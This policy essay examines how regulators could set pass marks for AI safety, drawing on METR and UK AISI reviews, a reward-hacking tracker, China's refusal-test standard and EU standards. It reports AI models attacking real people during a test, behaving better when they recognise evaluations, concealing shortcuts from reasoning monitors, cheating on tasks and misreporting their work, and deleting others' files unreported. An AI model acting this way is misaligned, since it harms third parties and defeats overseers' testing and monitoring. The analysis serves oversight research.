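How much several lines of evidence for alignment add up to depends on how independent they are. If each line cuts the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, four independent lines would reduce the probability from 50% to about 1.2%. If all four shared the same blind spot, together they might be worth little more than one, leaving the probability near 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which could weaken several of the four lines at once.

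Three researchers at METR, an outside evaluation organisation, checked the argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as "relatively lightweight", and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

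Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

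METR would have told a regulator that the risk was low but that Anthropic had not shown its models to be aligned. Regulators therefore have to specify whether a standard requires low risk or demonstrated alignment.

It makes sense that limited capability carried more weight. To show that a model cannot run a long covert operation, testers can give it every help and watch it fail. They can also use evidence from outside the laboratory. A June progress report from METR (2026) drew on open-ended challenge tasks, public information about AI's real-world performance, and "noteworthy absences of evidence", which are things people would probably have seen if models could do them. A model could mislead some of these checks by deliberately underperforming, but it would have to underperform for everyone who uses it. To show that a model would not attempt such an operation, testers need to sample the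 situations that matter and know that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

An assurance that a model is too weak to do serious harm doesn't last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities were becoming harder to measure. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest test network, a simulated company network into which its designers had planted no deliberate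 route of attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what the public versions would be allowed to do. A regulator that accepts "it could not do serious harm" as an assurance should set it to expire, probably within months.

### What more access changes

METR's access to Anthropic has varied a good deal. For a March review of an earlier model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) received an unredacted report and other materials. The October reviewers had only the internal report. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic began that month to give METR researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees.

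More access let METR learn more, but outsiders could not check most of what it learned. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who cannot see that evidence have to trust METR's reading of it.

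Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigations, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Before shared standards are set, Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the developer and the evaluator, and competitors can copy what works.

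*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is a harsher critique, which questions whether METR can check Anthropic at all. It points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The October review is some evidence that METR is not too soft, since it published a damaging verdict while Anthropic held a veto. The objection about authority is stronger, because nobody outside can know what an evaluator leaves out to keep its access. A regulator would therefore need a legal right to the evidence, one that cannot be withdrawn after an unwelcome finding.

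### Replaying an attack

AISI obtained more direct evidence about propensity, at first by accident. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

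Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The conditions were also unusual. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. AISI had also not told the models to avoid social engineering, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. A developer would raise both points when appealing a failed test. A regulator could answer that customers also set impossible tasks and leave out instructions, but the rule would need to specify beforehand whether tests under such conditions count.

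In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, after replaying the scenario and varying what the model was told. This tests the common excuse that the model thought the target was fictional. If that were right, the attack rate should have fallen when the model was told that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but it did not. When asked separately, the same model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Since it could evidently recognise the harm, a regulator should give little weight to a model's answers to ethical questions when predicting its conduct.

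AISI has since shown that a government body can run such a test before a model's release and without exposing anyone to harm. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI used other language models to simulate the whole environment. It turned off the classifiers that would normally block attacks, so the test measured the model's propensity to attack separately from its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A regulator could use that comparison even without agreement on what rate is acceptable.

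### What evaluation awareness does to a pass mark

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both, and the attack rate alone doesn't show which.

Simple arithmetic shows why this matters for a pass mark. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, *t* its rate of misconduct in those runs, and *u* its rate when it believes the situation is real. The test measures

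*m* = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs that it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.8%, which passes a 5% limit, although its rate in real use would be about 20%. If its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to just under 2%, and the developer can report that misbehaviour has more than halved.

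Extra testing helps less than one might expect. If a model recognises 95% of tests, only 50 of every 1,000 runs show how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Even if all 50 were clean, they would show only that *u*, the rate of misbehaviour under that belief, is below about 6%, because *n* clean trials bound a rate at roughly 3/*n*. The tester would also have to know which 50 they were, which is difficult because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

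A small experiment suggests that at least one current model behaves better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single environment. Still, the contrast suggests that knowing about a test changes some models' behaviour much more than others', so a regulator cannot correct every score by the same amount.

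A standard could require testers to report the figures with and without such a line, and apply the pass mark to the higher one. It could also require the developer to compare test results with what its monitoring finds in ordinary use. The second check is better in principle, because the test is supposed to predict behavior in real use, but it depends on the monitoring that METR found to be weaker than it had appeared.

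### How training can spoil a measure

Many developers and evaluators read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but training can make this evidence less reliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and learn not to mention them.

A regulator that measured how often a model discusses shortcuts in its written reasoning would record an improvement whether the model had stopped taking shortcuts or had only stopped mentioning them, and the developer could report that improvement in good faith. More generally, training a model against a measure can change the result without changing the model's conduct. A legal standard makes this more likely because it gives every developer a reason to train towards whatever the standard measures.

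At least one developer has run this risk. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August document, lists a section about Anthropic having exposed written reasoning to grading pressure. A standard that relies on written reasoning should therefore require developers to keep that reasoning out of training rewards as far as they can, report any exposure, and treat the evidence as weaker afterwards. The standard should also keep at least one measure that developers do not train on.

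### A 5% ceiling on cheating

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that makes it possible to try out a numerical rule. The tracker includes a benchmark of "reward hacking", which means passing a task's check without properly doing the task. For each of 20 models, the benchmark gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

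Suppose a law set a ceiling of 5% on this score. Seven of the models would fare as follows:

| Model | Cheating rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Pass |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Pass |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Pass |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Fail |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Fail |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Fail |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Fail |

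Faisal reports that the seven lowest rates among all 20 models belong to OpenAI and Anthropic.

There is a good case for such a ceiling. Several models already meet it, so developers could not object that it is impossible. It also avoids the argument over what alignment means in general, since few users want an agent that fakes its results. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the further argument that cheating on small tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. AISI's replay lends this some support, because Mythos 5 attacked no less often when it learned that a real person was the target. Cheating rates also vary so widely between models that many of the usual doubts about measurement don't matter for the models with the highest rates. A model that cheats in more than half of its runs would probably exceed the ceiling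 on any reasonable selection of ordinary tasks.

The doubts matter a great deal when a model's result is close to the 5% limit. To be 95% confident that a model measured at 4.1% is below 5%, a tester would need roughly 1,500 independent runs, and repeating the same 25 scenarios provides less evidence than running new ones. The average can also hide a consistent fault. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4% and pass.

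Whether Fable 5.2 passes depends on the choice of scenarios. It passes on Gray Swan's set, but it cheated in about 10% of runs on a different benchmark that peralice's group is developing, and would fail there. Harder or more specialised tasks can change the results for every model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in July and found that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

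The score also gives every instance of cheating the same weight. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. Under a 5% ceiling, a model that did this in 4% of runs would pass, while one that took harmless shortcuts in 8% would fail. User reports suggest that severity varies widely. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model graded the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. The complaints are unverified, and people probably complain more about serious harm, so the percentages don't measure how often such harm occurs, but the grades show what a severity scale might look like. METR's June progress report instead plotted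 incidents by how far an agent knowingly overstepped its instructions and how deceptive it was. Regulators could use either method to set a lower legal ceiling for severe or deceptive conduct than for the rest.

Someone also has to decide which runs count as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, and both can be unreliable. For example, peralice at first dismissed some flagged runs of Fable 5.2 as grading errors, then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Efroni's alternative is to build into each task a known shortcut that software can detect. This makes the verdict easier to defend in court, but the method counts only the shortcuts that the test's designers thought of.

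Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is sensible for a public tracker but would be harder to defend in a law, because a developer facing a fine will demand to see the test it failed. One answer would be to disclose the relevant items during an appeal and then replace them. A competitor that did badly would certainly also question Gray Swan's independence, because Gray Swan has advertised that Anthropic and OpenAI use its security platform. That doesn't show that the results are biased.

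Evaluation awareness, training towards the test and a lucky choice of scenarios all tend to make a model look better than it is, so a high cheating rate is strong evidence of a fault, but a low one is only weak evidence of alignment. A ceiling on the cheating rate would therefore work best as a necessary but not sufficient condition for unrestricted release. A developer whose model exceeded the ceiling would have to keep it off the market, or within tight limits, until the problem was fixed, and one whose model met it would still need evidence that the model could not do serious harm or that something would stop it.

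## China's test-question standard for generative AI services

China already sets numerical pass marks for AI models in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the full text in English. To apply the standard, a developer writes banks of test questions, draws a random sample, puts the sampled questions to its model and counts the unacceptable answers and the refusals.

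The standard covers services that use generative AI to provide the public with content such as text, images, audio or video. It mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a category that includes ordinary chatbots. It has no computation threshold, so a frontier model and a start-up's chatbot must meet the same pass marks. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, proposed the text. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

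### The 31 risks

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five categories:

| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or obscenity, spreading false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
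| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, endangering someone's health |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in, for example, medical or financial services |

CSET observes in the introduction to its translation of an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that governments elsewhere recognise some of these risks, such as bias and copyright infringement, while others are specific to China's censored internet.

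Fairness here means that a model doesn't produce discriminatory content, which is narrower than either American definition. If an employer used a chatbot to rank applicants and it placed women lower in polite language, an assessor would find nothing to mark as discriminatory in any single answer. The impact ratio would reveal the pattern, but the standard has no equivalent measure.

### Question banks and pass marks

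A developer must first build a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The library must cover the 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Developers use it to filter training data and to check user inputs and model outputs.

The developer also needs three question banks, updated monthly. The main one has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. A second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third at least 500 that it should answer. The tests then work as follows:

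| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
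| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Developers also may not collect data from any source in which more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks.

All these figures also appeared in TC260-003, a technical document that the committee issued in February 2024 and that AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces. The 2025 standard adds step-by-step assessment methods, checks for hidden backdoors in models, and a section on models that run on a phone or other device. It also moves the refusal test's 95% and 5% marks from the requirements to an appendix of reference methods. The main text now requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and answer all others.

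The current standard omits several other parts of the 2024 document. Under that document, companies had to submit an assessment report when they filed a service with the authorities, and those that assessed themselves needed signatures from their legal representative and the responsible managers. It allowed services to build on another company's foundation model only if that model had been filed, and called for checks on the supply of chips. It also told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive humans, replicate itself or help to make biological weapons. Removing that clause changed little in practice because it had no test attached, but it was the part of the document closest to what Western developers mean by alignment.

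### How a recommended standard gets its force

The T in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, so a company doesn't break the law just by departing from it. The standard gets its force from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which China issued in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that they govern every publicly available chatbot but exempt research and technology developed for use in other countries. Article 17 requires any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The standard shows companies what sort of assessment the CAC expects.

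Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, described the filing process in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company submits its self-assessment, keyword list, test questions and rules for labelling data. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts so officials can try the model before launch. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.

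The company runs the first of two tests, the published one, and may hire an outside agency to do so. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, from Bit Wise, reports that almost no companies had hired one by 2024. The authorities then run their own test, whose questions and pass marks are not public. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial offices often wanted higher scores than the published standard requires. It advised developers to demonstrate a refusal rate of at least 97% and to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000.

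One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail. The regulator withholds its acceptance, and the service stays off the market until the company fixes the model or gives up. For a company racing its competitors, this delay can be worse than a fine. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang argues that many companies need only register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance. Bit Wise's account supports Sheehan for new public chatbots. Zhang's description fits better when a company builds an application on an already filed model, because the application then goes through a simpler local registration. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*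 (2026), the CAC's notice for September and October, reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026, compared with 190 filed models in August 2024. Each live application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

Foreign companies go through the same process. 9to5Mac, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Apple was in effect forced to work with a Chinese AI company, and that the model it chose, Alibaba's Qwen3, had to pass the refusal test. In July 2026, Apple, Samsung, Huawei and four other phone makers completed filings for on-device AI, according to the Beijing News report *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (陈, 张 et al., 2026).

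### Why there are two refusal thresholds

China's standard tests both whether a model refuses prohibited questions and whether it answers legitimate ones. Both tests are needed because a model that refused everything would pass the first, and a model with no restrictions would pass the second.

Let *r* be the share of prohibited questions that a model refuses and *s* the share of legitimate questions that it refuses. The model passes if *r* is at least 0.95 and *s* is at most 0.05. A model that refuses everything has *r* = *s* = 1, and one that refuses at random, whatever the question, also has *r* = *s*. Neither can pass because no single rate meets both thresholds, so a model must tell the two kinds of question apart to pass.

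The legitimate questions must include at least 20 each on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. These questions have to be close enough to the prohibited ones that a developer can't simply have its model refuse anything that mentions politics. There is an exception for specialised models. The developer of a medical chatbot, for instance, can leave out the history questions, but must then include history among the subjects the chatbot refuses.

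The two refusal tests don't measure whether an answer is any good. A model that answers a history question with a slogan, for example, hasn't refused it. The 90% test might not catch the slogan either, because the standard treats useless answers as a risk only in sensitive services such as medicine. Other regulators could still copy the idea of pairing the two tests. Any rule that rewards a model for refusing requests, whether for stereotypes or for help with a weapon, also needs to measure how often the model refuses ordinary requests.

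### What 300 questions can show

A model that refuses 95% of a sample may refuse fewer prohibited questions in general. With 300 questions, the pass mark allows 15 wrong answers. Suppose the model's true refusal rate is 93%, so that it wrongly answers 7% of prohibited questions. We would expect 21 wrong answers, but the number varies from sample to sample. If the questions are independent, the probability of 15 or fewer is

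P(pass) = Σ C(300, *k*) × 0.07^*k* × 0.93^(300 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 15,

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions the model gets wrong. The sum is 10.3%, so this substandard model passes about one time in ten. If the developer can try six times with fresh questions and report the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.103)^6, or about 48%. The standard sets no limit on attempts and doesn't require developers to report failed ones.

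The same calculation for better models shows what different remedies would cost:

| True refusal rate | Passes one test of 300 | Passes at least one of six | Passes two in a row | Passes one test of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10.3% | 48% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 57% | 99% | 32% | 54% |
| 97% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

A model exactly at the legal limit fails a single test 43% of the time, which may be why NetEase advised companies to aim for 97%. If two passes in a row were required, a 93% model would almost always fail, and a 97% model's chance of passing would barely change. A single test of 1,000 questions would do slightly better on both counts, but the question bank, whose minimum size is 500, would have to grow.

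Neither change is enough if developers can keep retaking the test. A better rule would require the developer to register each attempt before drawing the questions, and would combine the results. Six attempts would then count as one test of 1,800 questions, which the 93% model would pass less than once in a thousand times. Each attempt also needs new questions, because samples drawn from the same bank of 500 overlap heavily and the six attempts would not be independent.

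A regulator could instead require evidence, at 95% confidence, that the true refusal rate is at least 95%. With 300 questions, it could allow only 8 wrong answers, an observed refusal rate of 97.3%, and a model with a true rate of 97% would fail more than half the time. With 1,000 questions, it could allow 38 wrong answers, an observed rate of 96.2%, and the same model would pass more than nine times in ten. Larger samples therefore protect good developers as well as the public, and refusals take little effort to collect.

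### Precise marks, loose questions

This design is attractive mainly because it gives a definite answer with little work. Testing a model's output requires people to read 1,600 answers, which takes about 53 hours at two minutes each. No American or European regulator in the earlier examples had anything as quick to check.

*EADC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Chinese institutions, presents China's approach as balancing development and security, with particular attention to whether regulation is practical to apply. 陈 and colleagues report that the industry analyst Ding Shaojiang (丁少将) made a similar case to the Beijing News, arguing that the phone filings gave companies a clear standard, helped them bring AI features to market and treated Chinese and foreign brands alike. The growth in filings is some evidence that the process hasn't stifled the industry.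 The claim of equal treatment is harder to accept because Apple has had to rely on a Chinese partner's model.

The standard's numbers are also less clear than they look, because each developer writes its own questions and its own procedures for judging the answers. Two models with refusal rates of 96% may have passed tests of very different difficulty. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model, but doesn't tell them to keep those questions out of the assessment, so a model may score high only because it has learned the questions. The authorities run their own tests, which reduces this problem but adds a secret standard to the published one.

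A model can pass overall while failing completely on one risk, a problem Gray Swan's average shares. The bank of questions that models should refuse needs only 20 on gender discrimination, so a model that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would score 96% on the whole bank and usually pass a random sample of 300. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, though 20 questions are too few to measure a refusal rate precisely.

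Direct questions also miss much of what determined users do. As Bit Wise points out, the tests don't require anyone to try to talk the model out of a refusal. The *EADC* benchmark is meant to fill this kind of gap. Its questions disguise prohibited subjects with jargon or homophones, split an illegal task into harmless-looking steps, or change the user's identity partway through a conversation. In a small preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the five leading models tested failed to recognise such risks.

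A larger gap is that the Chinese standard tests what a model produces in reply to a question and has no test of what an agent does with tools. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file could have described its work in acceptable words, leaving an assessor with no prohibited content to count. The standard also has no way to detect a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

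The standard sets by decree what a model should refuse, and users have no say. Its list of risks includes "harming the national image" alongside promoting terrorism. Because the definition of alignment includes doing what the law intends, a model that refuses to criticise the state may be well aligned in China. Settling disputes over values this way makes the rule easier to enforce, since officials don't have to wait for a public argument to end. But another country could adopt the paired thresholds and the question banks without the list of risks, because the thresholds work the same way whatever the questions are about.

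### Enforcement in 2026

CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". Companies must reassess a model after an important update, but the standard doesn't define "important", and a company that releases new versions every few weeks has a strong reason to call most of them minor. The rules on training data look hardest to enforce. Developers generally need consent to use personal information, and consent is difficult to get for text collected from across the internet. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on tracing data and protecting intellectual property were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could conceal non-compliant data from regulators.

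Inspections in 2026 gave these doubts some support. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau had local police examine models and services that had already completed filing or registration. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with their training data, and over 200 AI services had not carried out the security grading that Chinese law requires for networks, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). The police may have chosen companies they already suspected, so the percentage may not hold for the whole industry. Still, the results show that many services completed filing or registration with faults that inspectors later found.

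The bureau itself concluded that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety, according to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). It found that most operators concentrated on making their models say fewer wrong things and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data. One would expect this from a system whose clearest pass marks are for answers to questions. The bureau also warned that filing a base model doesn't exempt the applications built on it, and that a written policy may count as evidence against a company that can't show it followed the policy.

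It is unclear how much further the authorities will go. In a three-month campaign, they removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Magzter. In the same report, people familiar with the government's thinking said it didn't want to hold back innovation by regulating too much.

The standard's text has not changed since 2025, but TC260 has been working on related documents. In July 2026 its AI working group discussed further national standards and safety rules for particular industries, which were expected to go out for public comment, according to 每日新闻摘录's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). China is also leading work on a proposed international standard for generative AI risks, according to 新华网's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026). The document most relevant to frontier models is TC260's *AI Safety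 Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from September. It describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, warns that self-improving systems might develop beyond human control, and includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The framework is guidance, and the filing test still consists of questions and answers.

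## The EU's harmonised standards and its draft standard on bias

Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the European standards for the AI Act. Under their draft on risk management, each company would set its own limit for acceptable risk and then show that its system stays within it, whereas China's standard gives every developer the same pass marks. A company that follows the finished European standards will find it much easier to defend itself under the Act.

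### From a request to a legal presumption

The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has six steps:

1. The Commission requests standards and lists the legal requirements they should cover. It first did this for AI in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and amended the request in 2025.
2. A technical committee writes the drafts. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies, and seven Commission officials take part as observers without a vote.
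3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. Anyone can comment, and the national standards bodies vote.
4. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote before publication.
5. The Commission assesses whether the published standard meets the Act's requirements.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards, this puts the burden of proof on public authorities, so a regulator that doubts a company that has followed a cited standard has to show that the company's system falls short. Member states and the European Parliament can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

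Only one AI standard has completed all six steps. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that the Act requires of providers, meaning a company's documented procedures for keeping its products within the rules. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed its first enquiry, which closed in January 2026. Too few national bodies voted for it, both by number and when weighted by population, and the committee received 1,288 comments. The committee set aside five days in March to discuss the disputed comments. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The citation followed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

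The failed vote is good evidence that the enquiry is more than a formality.

The Commission does its own assessment with a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, use reproducible tests, avoid interpreting the law, and set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. These criteria are easier to meet for an electric plug than for bias, because nobody can say which bias is unacceptable without interpreting discrimination law. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

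### What the standards leave uncovered

All of this work concerns high-risk AI systems. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it is intended for a sensitive use in a field such as hiring, education, law enforcement or migration. The Commission has asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

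No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested one. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

This gap matters most when a company builds a high-risk system on someone else's model. Suppose a software firm sells a tool that uses a frontier model to rank job applicants. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system, so it would follow the bias standard. Article 10 of the Act concerns the data used to train, validate and test a system, but the firm probably can't inspect the model developer's training data. It can test the tool's rankings and correct its own instructions to the model, but any fault in the model remains in every other product built on it. When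 the same model gives career advice in an ordinary chatbot, the bias standard doesn't apply.

The request's ten subjects also don't include alignment. A provider could list deception as a hazard under the risk-management standard, but no heading in the request covers whether a system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Which bias counts

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, gives the scope of the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283. The draft defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether it comes from data or from the design of the algorithm. The scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against their own specification of the system. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the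 organisation that uses it.

Read narrowly, this sentence lets a company decide, through its specification, which biases count as unwanted. Suppose a company specifies that its hiring tool should favour applicants who are likely to stay for five years, and the tool marks down women who have taken career breaks. The company could argue that this gap isn't "unwanted" because it follows from the specification. The sentence can also be read more broadly, because the word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias and the scope places the whole sentence "in the context of the AI Act". Article 10 of the Act obliges providers to look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not anyone wanted them.

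The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of the two readings. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) recounts that the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning algorithm in 2013 to find errors and fraud in benefit applications. It used nationality as a risk factor and gave non-Dutch citizens higher risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. If the authorities' specification called for nationality as a risk factor, the bias was wanted in the draft's sense, and only the broader reading would cover it.

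The broader reading is probably right. In its 2023 request, the Commission asked for procedures to address "potential for proxy discrimination", in which a system relies on neutral data that closely track a protected trait. The Commission would have good grounds to refuse to cite a standard that let a company choose a definition that excluded such discrimination.

Even so, the scope doesn't specify a measure of bias or a threshold. Because measures of fairness can conflict, whoever picks the measure also decides who bears the errors. If the provider picks it, the provider can choose the measure on which its system scores best.

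There are respectable reasons for wording the scope this way. "Unwanted bias" is an established engineering term, and CEN and CENELEC had already adopted an international technical specification with those words in its title, according to *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025). A hiring tool is supposed to treat applicants differently, so engineers need a specification to distinguish faults from normal operation. Davis and Schmidt also point out that AI has so many uses, and bias depends so much on context, that a single standard could easily be too vague to help anyone or too prescriptive to fit most systems.

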